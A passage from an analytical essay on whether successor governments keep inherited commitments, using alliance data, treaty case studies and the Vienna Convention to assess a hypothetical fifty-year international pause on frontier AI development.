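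Elections seem to have had an effect of their own. In the model that accounted for them, democracies that held a national election during an operation were more likely to leave. A 2009 study by Tago found something similar among the countries that joined the United States in Iraq. Between 2003 and 2006, they were more likely to end their commitments in election months, but a change of leader by itself did not seem to matter. Governments may therefore break some unpopular promises before any turnover, to avoid losing office.

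### Whether polarisation has weakened the democratic advantage

The two mechanisms Leeds and Mattes describe depend on successive leaders needing some of the same voters, and on legislatures, courts and officials being willing and able to resist. Mattes worries that neither condition is secure. If voters divide into two hostile camps with few people between them, a new president has no centre to return to. A government may also reverse a policy just because the other side adopted it, even when its own supporters have no interest in it. If a democracy starts to exclude voters and weaken its courts, she expects its foreign policy to become less stable, as an autocracy's tends to be.

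She presents this as a concern about the future. The data for her book with Leeds end in 2018, two years into Trump's first term, and the results are averages across a century in which most democracies were less divided than the United States is now. She sees mixed evidence in that term. Congress prevented Trump from lifting sanctions on Russia, much as her theory would predict, but he also left several international agreements, including the nuclear deal with Iran.

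A recent commentary in The Strategist, *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order*, draws on research in the journal *International Affairs* and lists reasons to doubt American reliability, including polarisation, Biden's withdrawal from Afghanistan without consulting partners and Trump's talk of annexing Greenland. It nevertheless finds that America's core allies are not hedging against the possibility that the alliance will fail them. But allies may stay close to an unreliable partner because they have no better protector, so their loyalty does not show that they trust the next president.

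The lower reliability of alliances after 1945 is hard to attribute to polarisation, because that period includes decades of fairly moderate politics in most Western democracies. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds also trace the low figure for large alliances to a few related cases. For now, the claim that polarisation has eroded the democratic advantage relies on a plausible mechanism and some prominent American examples.

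### How the choice of promises affects the record

All these studies cover only promises that states chose to make. States tend to sign what they expect to keep, so a high rate of compliance may reflect easy promises more than reliable governments. Suppose states consider 100 treaties. Sixty require little beyond what the states would do anyway, and the states would keep 90% of those. The other 40 are demanding, and the states would keep 40% of those. If they sign only the easy ones, researchers will find a compliance rate of 90%. A negotiator who applied that figure to a demanding treaty would overestimate its chance of being kept by 50 percentage points.

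In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) argue that democratic leaders are more careful about what they sign because they expect voters to punish them for a broken promise. Using alliances from 1815 to 2003, they found that alliances among democracies were more likely to require only consultation in a crisis. When democracies did promise to defend one another, they were more likely to limit when the promise applied.

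Weak promises of this sort are common. Among alliances that require members to coordinate militarily against an adversary, 32% contain only a promise to consult. In 1912, Britain and France agreed to discuss joint action if a crisis came, but stated that neither had committed itself to fight, so either could have stayed out of a war without violating the agreement. Of the treaties that promise defence, 45% apply only under stated conditions. When the United States joined the Southeast Asian defence treaty, it limited its duty to fight to cases of "communist aggression", so it would not have to help Pakistan in a war against India.

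Chiba and colleagues write that "screening is endogenous to constraint", meaning that the states an agreement would bind most tightly also examine it most closely before they sign. Researchers who find that democracies keep their alliances therefore cannot easily tell whether the treaty constrained the government or the government had only promised what it already meant to do.

Before agreeing to the fifty-year pause, B's lawyers might ask for an exemption in national emergencies, a right to leave on a year's notice, or a five-year term with an option to renew. Chiba and colleagues cite research suggesting that leaders who are unsure of their future interests use escape clauses and short terms in this way. B would then be very likely to comply, because its duties would end when they became inconvenient. If A insisted on removing these clauses, B might refuse to sign. But a democracy that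 made an unconditional promise after such scrutiny would give A better evidence of its intentions than a government that had nothing to fear from breaking one.

Selection does not always favour easy promises, because governments make some of their firmest promises when their successors are most likely to dislike them. Mattes (2012), in *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, studied alliances between 1945 and 2003 and found that governments were more likely to choose a defence pact over a consultation pact when they expected to lose power soon to people with different preferences. A defence pact leaves a successor less discretion, so this finding fits de Figueiredo's argument about parties that fix a policy before they lose office.

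The sample of tested alliances is also skewed. FFI notes that the studies of wartime reliability include only alliances that faced an interstate war, which leaves out those that deterred an attack. An aggressor has good reason to attack states whose allies look likely to abandon them, so the alliances in the data may be weaker than average. That would make allies in general look less reliable than they are.

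This second bias partly offsets the first in studies of alliances, but it would do so much less for restraint agreements, because no outside aggressor picks out the weakest ones to test. The temptation to break a restraint agreement comes from inside each party and is always present. States would be just as inclined to sign promises that are easy to keep, so alliance figures are more likely to overstate than understate how well they would keep a demanding promise of restraint.

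### From promises to act to promises to hold back

An alliance mostly obliges a state to do something expensive when somebody else chooses, while a restraint commitment obliges it to refrain every day from something profitable. Chiba and colleagues used an alliance data set that includes promises of non-aggression, a simple kind of restraint commitment, but they left agreements containing only such promises out of their count of consultation pacts.

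A new leader can usually keep a promise of restraint by doing nothing, but doing nothing when an ally is attacked breaks an alliance. To develop a forbidden technology, B's new government would have to fund a programme, hire scientists and perhaps change the law, and parliament or officials could obstruct each step. Veto points should therefore protect promises of restraint better than they protect promises to fight.

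That advantage disappears if private firms can build the technology. B then has to keep inspecting laboratories and prosecuting offenders for as long as the pause lasts. A new government could undo the agreement by cutting the inspectors' budget. Officials who might have delayed a weapons programme could not protect the pause in the same way, because the government would not need to start a programme to end it.

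States also break alliances and restraint agreements for different reasons. A state that abandons an ally avoids the losses of a war, whereas a state that breaks a restraint agreement might gain lasting control over the others. Few governments in the alliance record could have gained that much by breaking a promise, so the record gives little idea of how many would resist the temptation. Breaches of restraint agreements would also be harder to count. An ally's failure to fight is visible to everyone, but a secret laboratory may go undiscovered for years, so a data set of these agreements would record some of the worst offenders as compliant.

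A failure rate that an alliance could survive might make a restraint agreement impossible. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* asks why states ever form alliances with unreliable partners, since such an ally may leave a state more vulnerable than having none. An ally that fails one time in three can still be worth having if the state also keeps a strong army of its own. But a party to a pause has given up the capability that would protect it if the others cheat. At the earlier threshold of 20%, it could not accept a partner with that failure rate.

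The finding about supporting coalitions probably carries over best to promises of restraint, because it concerns why a government loses interest in an inherited promise, and the reasons are much the same whether the promise is to act or to hold back. In the fifty-year pause, A could learn more from which industries and regions the pause has hurt, and whether B's opposition could win power with their votes, than from B's overall record of keeping treaties.

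## Restraint agreements that met a new government

Averages over many alliances can't show how a particular promise failed, or whether it would have failed without a change of government. Following single agreements from signature to end helps with both questions. Several of the cases below are closer to the fifty-year pause than an alliance is, because a party agreed not to do something it could have done. Nearly all the cases involve the United States, and some are well known because they failed, so they don't show how often new governments break promises.

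### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

In October 1994, the United States and North Korea ended an eighteen-month crisis by signing the Agreed Framework. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea was to stop running and building the reactors that Washington suspected were part of a secret weapons programme. In exchange, it would get two reactors of a type less useful for making bombs, and fuel oil until they were ready. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, gives 2003 as the target date for the reactors and puts the oil at 500,000 tons a year after an initial period. North Korea also agreed to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that barred both countries from having uranium enrichment plants.

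President Bill Clinton did not ask the Senate to approve the agreement as a treaty, but he needed money from Congress every year to pay for the oil. Less than three weeks after the signing, his Republican opponents won both houses. Six months into the agreement, *The U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Agreement*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, found that North Korea had kept the freeze but had diverted some of the oil to military use. In 1998 North Korea test-launched a long-range missile, and Congress made further funding depend on a certification about missile exports. The Carnegie Endowment (1998), a foreign-policy institute, thought this condition might be impossible to meet and pointed out that the agreement had never covered missiles. The United States was therefore already having difficulty keeping its side of the bargain while Clinton was still in office.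 The reactors also fell years behind schedule, and builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002.

George W. Bush became president in January 2001. Some of his appointees were known to oppose the agreement, but his government kept funding the oil for almost two years. In October 2002 he sent a diplomat, James Kelly, to Pyongyang. Kelly was the first senior American to negotiate there since the inauguration, according to the Center for American Progress. He told the North Koreans that the United States knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb that was separate from the plutonium reactors under the freeze. Washington announced that North Korea had admitted to the programme. North Korea has several times denied admitting this, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*.

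That November, the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Says Nuclear Pact With U.S. Has Fallen Apart* reported Kelly's account that his hosts already considered the agreement dead. The United States and its partners stopped the oil the same month. North Korea then expelled the international inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It tested a bomb in October 2006. By then the consortium in charge of the two promised reactors had abandoned them, and nothing of the agreement survives today.

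Each government says the other broke the Agreed Framework. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* quotes Bush as saying in March 2003, "The United States honored its side of the agreement. North Korea didn't." North Korean state media replied with *U.S. Indicted for Ditching DPRK-U.S. Agreed Framework* (2003), which accuses the United States of cutting off the only part of the deal it had ever carried out, and Bush of wanting to scrap the deal before he took office. The document is propaganda, but the oil did stop and the reactors were badly late. *Did North Korea Cheat* suggests that the Bush administration raised the uranium charge when it did to frighten South Korea and Japan out of growing friendlier with the North.

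Another commentary from that October, the Nautilus Institute's *The Agreed Framework Is Dead, Long Live the Agreed Framework*, accepts part of both cases. It finds "no innocent explanation" for the enrichment, but also says the breach gave a perfect opportunity to officials who had wanted to drop the agreement all along. This account fits the order of events better than either government's version.

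The agreement might have failed even if Clinton's party had stayed in power, because North Korea's breach didn't depend on Bush. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that Kelly called the enrichment programme "several years old", so it must have begun before Bush took office. *Agreed Framework*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, quotes Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department under Clinton, as saying that officials knew of the cheating from 1998.

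The American response did depend on who governed. Clinton's officials had faced a similar suspicion in 1998, over an underground site at Kumchang-ri. They negotiated access, inspectors found no violation, and the freeze continued. In 2002 Bush's officials believed that the enrichment programme was at an early stage. A government that valued the plutonium freeze could have kept supplying oil while it negotiated over uranium enrichment, though nobody can know whether North Korea would have given up enrichment. The agreement would probably have reached a crisis under any president, but the freeze would have had a fair chance of surviving that crisis under a president more favourable to the agreement.

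A new government that dislikes an inherited promise may therefore not need to break it. It can wait for the other side to violate the agreement and then decline to repair the damage. In the fifty-year pause, B's old ministers would have settled a minor violation by A in private, but the new ones could use it to leave the agreement.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran accepted inspections and limits on its uranium enrichment under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions.

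Four months earlier, during the talks, 47 Republican senators had written an open letter to Iran's leaders, reproduced in the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton and 46 Fellow Senators to Send Open Letter*. The senators wrote that President Barack Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain, perhaps for decades. They added that the next president could revoke any deal Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen". The letter told Iran, in effect, that p, the chance of a hostile successor in the game described earlier, was high.

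USIP's *GOP Letter and Responses* collects the replies. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, answered that a new administration is still bound by the international obligations of the previous one, and that the deal would also involve five other powers and the UN Security Council. Vice-President Joe Biden objected that most American commitments abroad take effect without a vote in Congress, and that the letter would make it harder for future presidents of either party to negotiate.

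Zarif's argument depended on the deal being legally binding. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that the State Department later told a Republican congressman, Mike Pompeo, that the JCPOA was not a treaty, an executive agreement or even a signed document, and that it reflected "political commitments". *Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that this weak form contributed to the deal's failure. But a treaty requires 67 votes in the Senate, and 47 of the 100 senators had just signed a letter against the negotiations, so Obama could hardly have obtained one. The opposition that kept the deal legally weak also later ended it, so the legal form may have done less harm by itself than it seems.

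Iran knew all this and accepted the deal anyway, perhaps partly because it kept the knowledge and much of the equipment it needed to start enriching again. If the United States withdrew, Iran would lose trade and time but could rebuild its programme. Being able to recover from a betrayal lets a party accept a much higher p.

Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, became president in January 2017. He objected above all that some of its limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles. In his first months he twice certified to Congress that Iran was complying, but in October 2017 he refused to certify the deal. In the spring of 2018 he replaced his secretary of state and his national security adviser, who had both favoured staying in, and made Pompeo secretary of state. He took the United States out of the deal on 8 May. *Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA*, the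 White House memorandum on the exit, cites only two breaches of the deal's limits. Both occurred in 2016, before Trump took office, when Iran held too much heavy water, a material used in some reactors.

Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year while the Europeans tried to keep some trade going. From 2019 it exceeded them step by step. When Biden became president in 2021 and tried to return to the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again, and his officials replied that no president could give one. Iran also had a new, harder-line president, Ebrahim Raisi. The talks failed. In the *E3 joint statement on Iran* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025), the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany blame Iran and say it rejected two offers in 2022. A change of government had ended the deal, and Biden's election could not restore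 it because Iran by then expected another change.

#### The snapback clause

The deal's designers had prepared for a different danger, that Iran would cheat and a friendly great power would protect it. Any permanent member of the Security Council can normally veto new sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, reversed this. If a participant notified the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. A single dissatisfied government with a veto could therefore restore the sanctions, even if Russia or China objected.

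The United States tried to use this clause in 2020, two years after leaving. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt as invalid, according to a statement by opponents of the 2025 snapback quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*. The three European states, which were still participants, triggered the clause on 28 August 2025. They cited an estimate by the UN's nuclear inspectors that Iran held 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, and the inspectors had not regained access.

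On 19 September, only four of the fifteen Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The UN confirmed that six earlier resolutions came back into force on 27 September (note quoted in AKP, *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran*, 2025). Iran disputes this, arguing in letters to the UN that the Europeans had in effect left the deal themselves and had skipped the required dispute procedure (summarised in bne IntelliNews, *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*).

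By 2025, Britain, France and Germany had all changed leaders since the deal, Britain five times, but none of the three had left it. This fits the finding that new governments in democracies usually keep inherited agreements, and makes the American exit look less typical. The snapback clause was a penalty that successors could not quietly drop, but it applied only to Iran. The deal had no comparable penalty for an American president who left. Iran's remedy was to stop complying itself, which Trump was prepared to accept.

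Without the change of president in 2017, the United States would very probably have stayed in the Iran nuclear deal for at least some years, since Iran was keeping to the main limits and the other parties wanted to continue. The deal might still have failed later, because Congress remained hostile, several limits were due to expire, and the power to restore UN sanctions through snapback was to end in October 2025.

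#### A later promise between the same governments

A more recent case suggests that distrust can undermine an agreement even when the same people remain in office. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and in June Washington and Tehran signed an interim memorandum. It soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, which once carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Trump was still president and Abbas Araghchi was still Iran's foreign minister. In August, Araghchi refused to start talks while, in his view, Washington was breaching the memorandum, according to Reuters' *Talks with US won’t happen while interim deal is breached* (2026). On 1 December the two sides were still deadlocked and the US navy was blockading Iran's ports, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

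Both governments now want assurances about the future. Washington is asking for written guarantees that Iran will get rid of its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’*. Araghchi has asked what use an agreement would be if the other side violated it two months later, according to NDTV Profit's *Iran's Foreign Minister Araghchi Outlines US Deal Terms, Dismisses Any Agreement*. Two months is far less than a presidential term, so he is worried about the government he is dealing with as well as the next one.

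### The United States and the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for limiting greenhouse gas emissions. It is legally required to report its progress but not to meet the target. President Obama pledged to cut American emissions to at least 26% below their 2005 level by 2025, and he joined the agreement on his own authority, without a Senate vote. His successors have used the same authority to leave and rejoin.

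| Step | Decision | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| Obama joins | September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Trump leaves | Announced June 2017, formal notice November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Biden rejoins | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump leaves again | Ordered 20 January 2025, formal notice a week later | 27 January 2026 |

The first US exit from the Paris Agreement took so long because no country could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and the notice took another year to take effect. The United States formally left the day after Trump lost the 2020 election. The delay preserved little except membership, since Trump had announced in June 2017 that his government would immediately stop carrying out the agreement. For the second exit, only the one-year notice period applied.

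Each of the last three steps followed a change of the party in the White House, and two of them came on inauguration day. Emissions and climate science hardly differed between 19 and 20 January 2021, but the president's supporting coalition had changed. Trump's drew on coal and oil regions, while Biden's included voters who wanted faster action on climate. It is hard to find a clearer case of a change of government alone undoing a promise, although the United States could have stayed in throughout and still missed its targets.

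No other country followed when the United States first left the Paris Agreement. The remaining parties lost little by staying, because each had chosen its own target and many wanted cleaner energy for their own reasons. They also let the United States rejoin within a month of Biden's request. That leniency made returning easy, but it also gave later presidents reason to expect that leaving would do little lasting harm to their country's place in the agreement.

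An agreement on emissions can survive a member leaving and rejoining. Four years of American absence add to warming, but a later government can make up some of the loss by cutting emissions faster. In the fifty-year pause, B could do irreversible harm the first time it left, so A would gain nothing from B's right to rejoin.

The United States remains outside the Paris Agreement. In January 2026 Trump also ordered its withdrawal from the parent treaty, the UN climate convention, even though the Senate had approved that treaty in 1992.

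### The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel

Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, after four wars in a generation. Israel agreed to return the Sinai peninsula, which it had captured in 1967. Egypt agreed to recognise Israel, open the Suez Canal to its ships and keep only limited forces in most of Sinai. The parliaments of both countries approved the treaty, which has no withdrawal clause. A multinational force of observers has patrolled Sinai since 1982.

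In October 1981, Islamist soldiers murdered Anwar Sadat, the president who had signed the treaty. His vice-president, Hosni Mubarak, took over with the same backers and kept the peace for almost thirty years.

The changes of government from 2011 on were much more drastic. Mass protests forced Mubarak out in February 2011, and a council of generals took power. The next day it announced that Egypt would honour its international treaties. In a Pew Research Center survey that spring, 54% of Egyptians wanted to annul the treaty with Israel, and in September a crowd stormed the Israeli embassy in Cairo. In June 2012 voters elected Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement that had opposed the treaty from the beginning, but he kept it too. The army removed him in July 2013, and the general who led the coup, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, later worked more closely with Israel against militants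 in Sinai.

In 29 months, Egypt had changed its rulers and its regime more than once, and a majority of the public had wanted to end the treaty with Israel. The most convincing explanation for the treaty's survival is that the army kept control of defence policy throughout. Morsi was president, but the generals commanded the troops and would have had to fight any war that followed a break with Israel. They also received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, which a break would have put at risk. An estimate of p based only on elections and opinion polls would have been far too high, because the group whose interests mattered most for this promise stayed in place.

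Egypt also had little to gain from a breach. It had already recovered Sinai and might have lost it again in a war against a stronger Israel. A successor could satisfy public anger without breaking the treaty. In April 2012, for example, Egypt's state gas company cancelled its contract to supply Israel, officially over unpaid bills.

The treaty was also flexible. Its military limits can change if both countries agree, and Israel repeatedly allowed Egypt to send extra troops into Sinai after 2011 to fight militants. In August 2012 Egypt moved in tanks without clearing it with Israel first. Israel complained, and the two armies settled the matter. If the limits had been fixed, the move would have been a breach that Israel had to punish or ignore.

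Egypt's treaty with Israel survived the change of government, but a different successor might have broken it. Morsi's presidency is weak evidence either way, because he governed for only a year and did not control the army. Nobody knows what the Brotherhood would have done with full power for a decade. The case is better evidence about the generals, who kept the treaty despite intense public pressure because it served their interests.

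The war in Gaza that began in October 2023 led Egypt and Israel to accuse each other of exceeding the treaty's military limits near their border. Neither renounced the treaty, and in December 2025 Israel approved a deal to sell Egypt up to $35 billion worth of gas.

The conditions that protected this treaty would be hard to reproduce in the fifty-year pause. Egypt's generals could not have dominated Israel by breaking their word, but B's new government might be able to dominate A by breaking its own. If B's army disliked the pause, it could be the first to urge the government to use the technology. A might still look for a group in B that will keep its influence whoever wins office, and try to give that group a lasting interest in keeping the agreement.

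### The 2023 US executive order on AI

In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any existing model was thought to have used in training. The order did not ban building such models or promise anything to another state. But a pause on AI would need this kind of reporting, and the order shows how quickly a new government can end it.

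Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had little legal protection, because any president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders alone. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, calling it an obstacle to innovation. Trump revoked it within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it, so the new administration had little to dismantle.

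The order would almost certainly have stayed in force without a change of government. Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, had helped present it as vice-president, and no technical development forced a reversal in January 2025. Foreign governments had no rights under the order, so they had no grounds to retaliate. If A had been relying on B's own reporting system to check a pause, it would have lost its information about B's laboratories on the day a less friendly government took charge of them. Inspectors who answer to both parties, like the observers in Sinai, would be harder for a new government to dismiss.

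### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. Anthropic could amend this policy by itself, and no other developer had promised anything in return.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewritten version of the policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Dario Amodei had led the company since its founding, so largely the same people made and withdrew the promise.

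The change had more to do with the company's competition than with who ran it. A developer that pauses loses more as its rivals catch up, because they can take its customers and researchers while it waits. A company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can also argue that pausing would leave the field to less careful developers. Critics can answer that a pledge to pause is most useful in a close race, when every developer is tempted to cut corners, and that an exception for close races removes much of its value. Both arguments could have been made in 2023, but by 2026 the argument against pausing had become much more pressing for the company, and the policy imposed no penalty for changing its terms.

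Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic's leaders changed their beliefs and how much they responded to pressure. Either way, to predict the outcome, A would have had to ask how much keeping the pledge would disadvantage the company once competitors had caught up, rather than who would succeed its leaders. A mutual agreement could have reduced that disadvantage by stopping the competitors too, which one company's promise could not do.

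## Whether a new government is bound by its predecessor's treaties

Under international law, the party to a treaty is the state, and its obligations continue whoever governs it. B therefore remains bound by its fifty-year pause with A when new ministers take office in year ten, even if they object that they never signed it. Ministers who dislike the pause can withdraw in a way the law allows, but if they simply stop observing it, B has broken the treaty.

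### Personal and real treaties

In early modern Europe most treaties were agreements between monarchs, and it was often unclear whether a treaty still held after the king who made it died. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius distinguished personal treaties, which last only as long as the ruler who made them, from real treaties, which bind the state. He thought a treaty with a free people was real by nature and would survive even if that people later accepted a king, because the body was the same although it had a new head. He also thought a king's name on a treaty did not make it personal, since the name might only show who had negotiated it.

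The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel turned this into a set of tests in *The Law of Nations* (1758). A treaty was real if its text made it perpetual, set a term of years or extended it to the king's successors, or if its purpose was the good of the state. A promise to keep a particular family on its throne was personal. In doubtful cases, Vattel presumed that a treaty was real if it benefited both sides and personal if it was burdensome. The fifty-year pause would easily count as real, because it has a fixed term and protects both A and B.

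In 1790, Spain asked revolutionary France for ships to use against Britain, relying on a pact that the two countries' Bourbon kings had made in 1761. France's new National Assembly voted to honour the pact's defensive terms but wanted to renegotiate it as a treaty between nations. Spain doubted that the help would come and settled with Britain.

Modern law treats almost all treaties as "real", meaning that they bind the state even when its government changes. The rule suits governments because they inherit rights under treaties as well as duties. Without it, no state could borrow money or make peace for longer than its current rulers were likely to stay in power. Whether a government has the moral right to bind later generations is a separate question.

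### The Bolshevik repudiation

The Bolsheviks made the most ambitious challenge to the rule. In November 1917, the day after they seized power in Russia, they annulled the old government's secret treaties insofar as these served landowners, capitalists and annexation. In February 1918 they cancelled all of Russia's foreign state loans. A month later they made a separate peace with Germany, although Russia had promised its allies in 1914 not to.

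At a conference in Genoa in 1922, Soviet diplomats argued as a matter of principle that revolutionary governments need not respect the obligations of the governments they overthrow. Because France was Russia's largest creditor, they reminded the French that their own revolutionaries had claimed in 1792 that the treaties of tyrants did not bind a sovereign people.

Other governments rejected the argument, and the Soviet government did not apply it consistently. For example, it kept Russia's claim to the Chinese Eastern Railway in Manchuria, which it could do only as the same state that had held the claim under the tsars. But the creditors had little means of making it pay. Britain recognised the Soviet government in 1924 and the United States in 1933, both with the debts still outstanding. In 1997 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, a small fraction of what French investors had lost.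 The rule that a new government is bound by its predecessor's commitments had survived for eighty years, but it had done nothing for the allies who lost the support of Russia's army when Russia left the war in 1918.

### The Tinoco arbitration

A much smaller dispute produced a clearer ruling. In January 1917 Costa Rica's secretary of war, Federico Tinoco, overthrew the president. He won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259, introduced a new constitution and governed until he resigned in August 1919. In 1920 the restored government passed a law annulling every contract his government had made with private persons. Britain objected on behalf of the Royal Bank of Canada, which held 998,000 colones in banknotes from Tinoco's time, and an oil company with a concession to explore four of the country's eight provinces. Both states agreed to let William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the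 United States, decide.

In the award reprinted in the United Nations' *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923), Taft held that the acts of Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica because Tinoco had really governed. The courts had sat, the legislature had passed laws, and no rival government had existed on Costa Rican soil. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's rule had violated the constitution of 1871. Taft replied that every revolution breaks the old constitution, so if legality were the test, no revolution could ever produce a government. Costa Rica also argued that Britain itself had never recognised Tinoco's government. Taft rejected this too, because the United States and its wartime allies had refused recognition out of disapproval of how Tinoco took power, which was weak evidence about whether he held it.

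Britain still recovered very little. The bank had paid out $200,000 knowing that it would support Tinoco and his brother in exile, so Taft did not regard the payment as a loan to the state. He gave the bank only a $100,000 mortgage that Costa Rica had obtained on the brother's estates. The oil concession failed because it included tax exemptions that only the full Congress could grant under Tinoco's own constitution, and just one chamber had approved it. Tinoco could have escaped the contract on that ground, so his successors could too.

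The case concerned contracts, but Taft relied on legal writers who said the same of treaties. If they were right, an elected government inherits the promises of the junta it replaces. A should check that B's ministers have the authority to sign, since a later government will look for any flaw. Costa Rica had also agreed to arbitrate and to accept the result, and a stronger state might have refused.

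### Ways out under the Vienna Convention

The main code on treaties is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which grows out of states' consistent practice. B's new lawyers would probably search it for a way out of the treaty.

B's parliament could repeal the law that put the pause into effect, or its courts could strike it down. Neither would excuse B, because under Article 27 a state may not cite its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The repeal would still take effect inside B, where the police would stop enforcing the pause, but B would be in breach of its duty to A.

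Article 46 makes one exception. A state can disown its consent to a treaty if giving it violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties, and if the violation was "manifest", meaning obvious to any state acting normally and in good faith. Nigeria tried a version of this argument after a change of government. Its head of state, Yakubu Gowon, signed a declaration with Cameroon on their sea boundary in June 1975, and fellow officers deposed him the next month. Later Nigerian governments maintained that he had needed the approval of the Supreme Military Council. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, rejected the argument. It held that heads of state can normally commit their states and that Cameroon had no duty to keep track of Nigeria's constitutional arrangements. This test is much stricter than the one Taft applied to the oil concession. A can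 make the argument even harder for a later government of B to use by requiring B's parliament to ratify the pause.

If the treaty is valid, the new government can leave it only as its text allows or with every party's consent, under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Many treaties have no withdrawal clause, and for these Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give twelve months' notice. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN secretary-general replied that it needed the consent of all the other parties. The peace treaty between Egypt and Israel also lacks a withdrawal clause, so a Muslim Brotherhood government that wanted to end it would have had no obvious lawful way to do so alone.

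Under Article 55, a treaty with many parties continues even if their number falls below the minimum that brought it into force, unless its text provides otherwise. This could leave the remaining members of a pause bound while those that left race ahead. If five states sign and two leave, the other three still owe one another restraint unless the treaty has a clause that releases them.

As a last resort, B could argue that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary tried this argument after the fall of communism. In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It abandoned the work in 1989, and its first freely elected government terminated the treaty in 1992, citing political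 changes among other reasons. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected this argument, holding that the old political order had not been an essential basis for an agreement about energy and navigation, but Hungary still never built its dam.

A change of regime will therefore rarely qualify by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests a change that might qualify, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. But any competent negotiator would anticipate this. If the treaty contained export controls against outsiders, B could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the problem.

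### Who can undo a promise in the United States

International law determines whether B still owes restraint to A, while B's domestic law determines who can stop B from complying, and how fast. Helfer explains in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* that some withdrawals end a treaty's force in domestic law while the state remains bound under international law, and others do the reverse. He adds that the executive usually decides to withdraw on its own. In the United States, much depends on the form of the promise.

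| Form of the commitment | Who makes it | Who can end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | In practice, the president alone | The treaty's notice period, often 3 to 12 months |
| Statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | The same, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | Months or years, or never if one house refuses |
| Agency regulation | The agency, after public comment | The agency, by the same procedure | Often a year or more |
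| Executive agreement | The president | The president | Any notice period in the agreement |
| Executive order or political commitment | The president | The president | The same day |

The Iran nuclear deal belonged in the last row, and American membership of the Paris Agreement in the row above it. But even if the Senate had approved them as treaties, a later president might have been able to end them alone, because the US Constitution does not specify who may end a treaty. When President Jimmy Carter gave notice in 1978 that he was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power. Later presidents have acted as if they have it. In 2023 Congress passed a law that forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress, but no court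 has tested it.

A statute is much harder to undo than a treaty, since either house of Congress can block its repeal. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress made it a crime under American law to make or possess chemical weapons. If a president left the convention, private companies that made or possessed them would still face prosecution. A pause written into both a treaty and a criminal statute would have the same protection. The statute would be weaker against the government itself, because the president directs the prosecutors.

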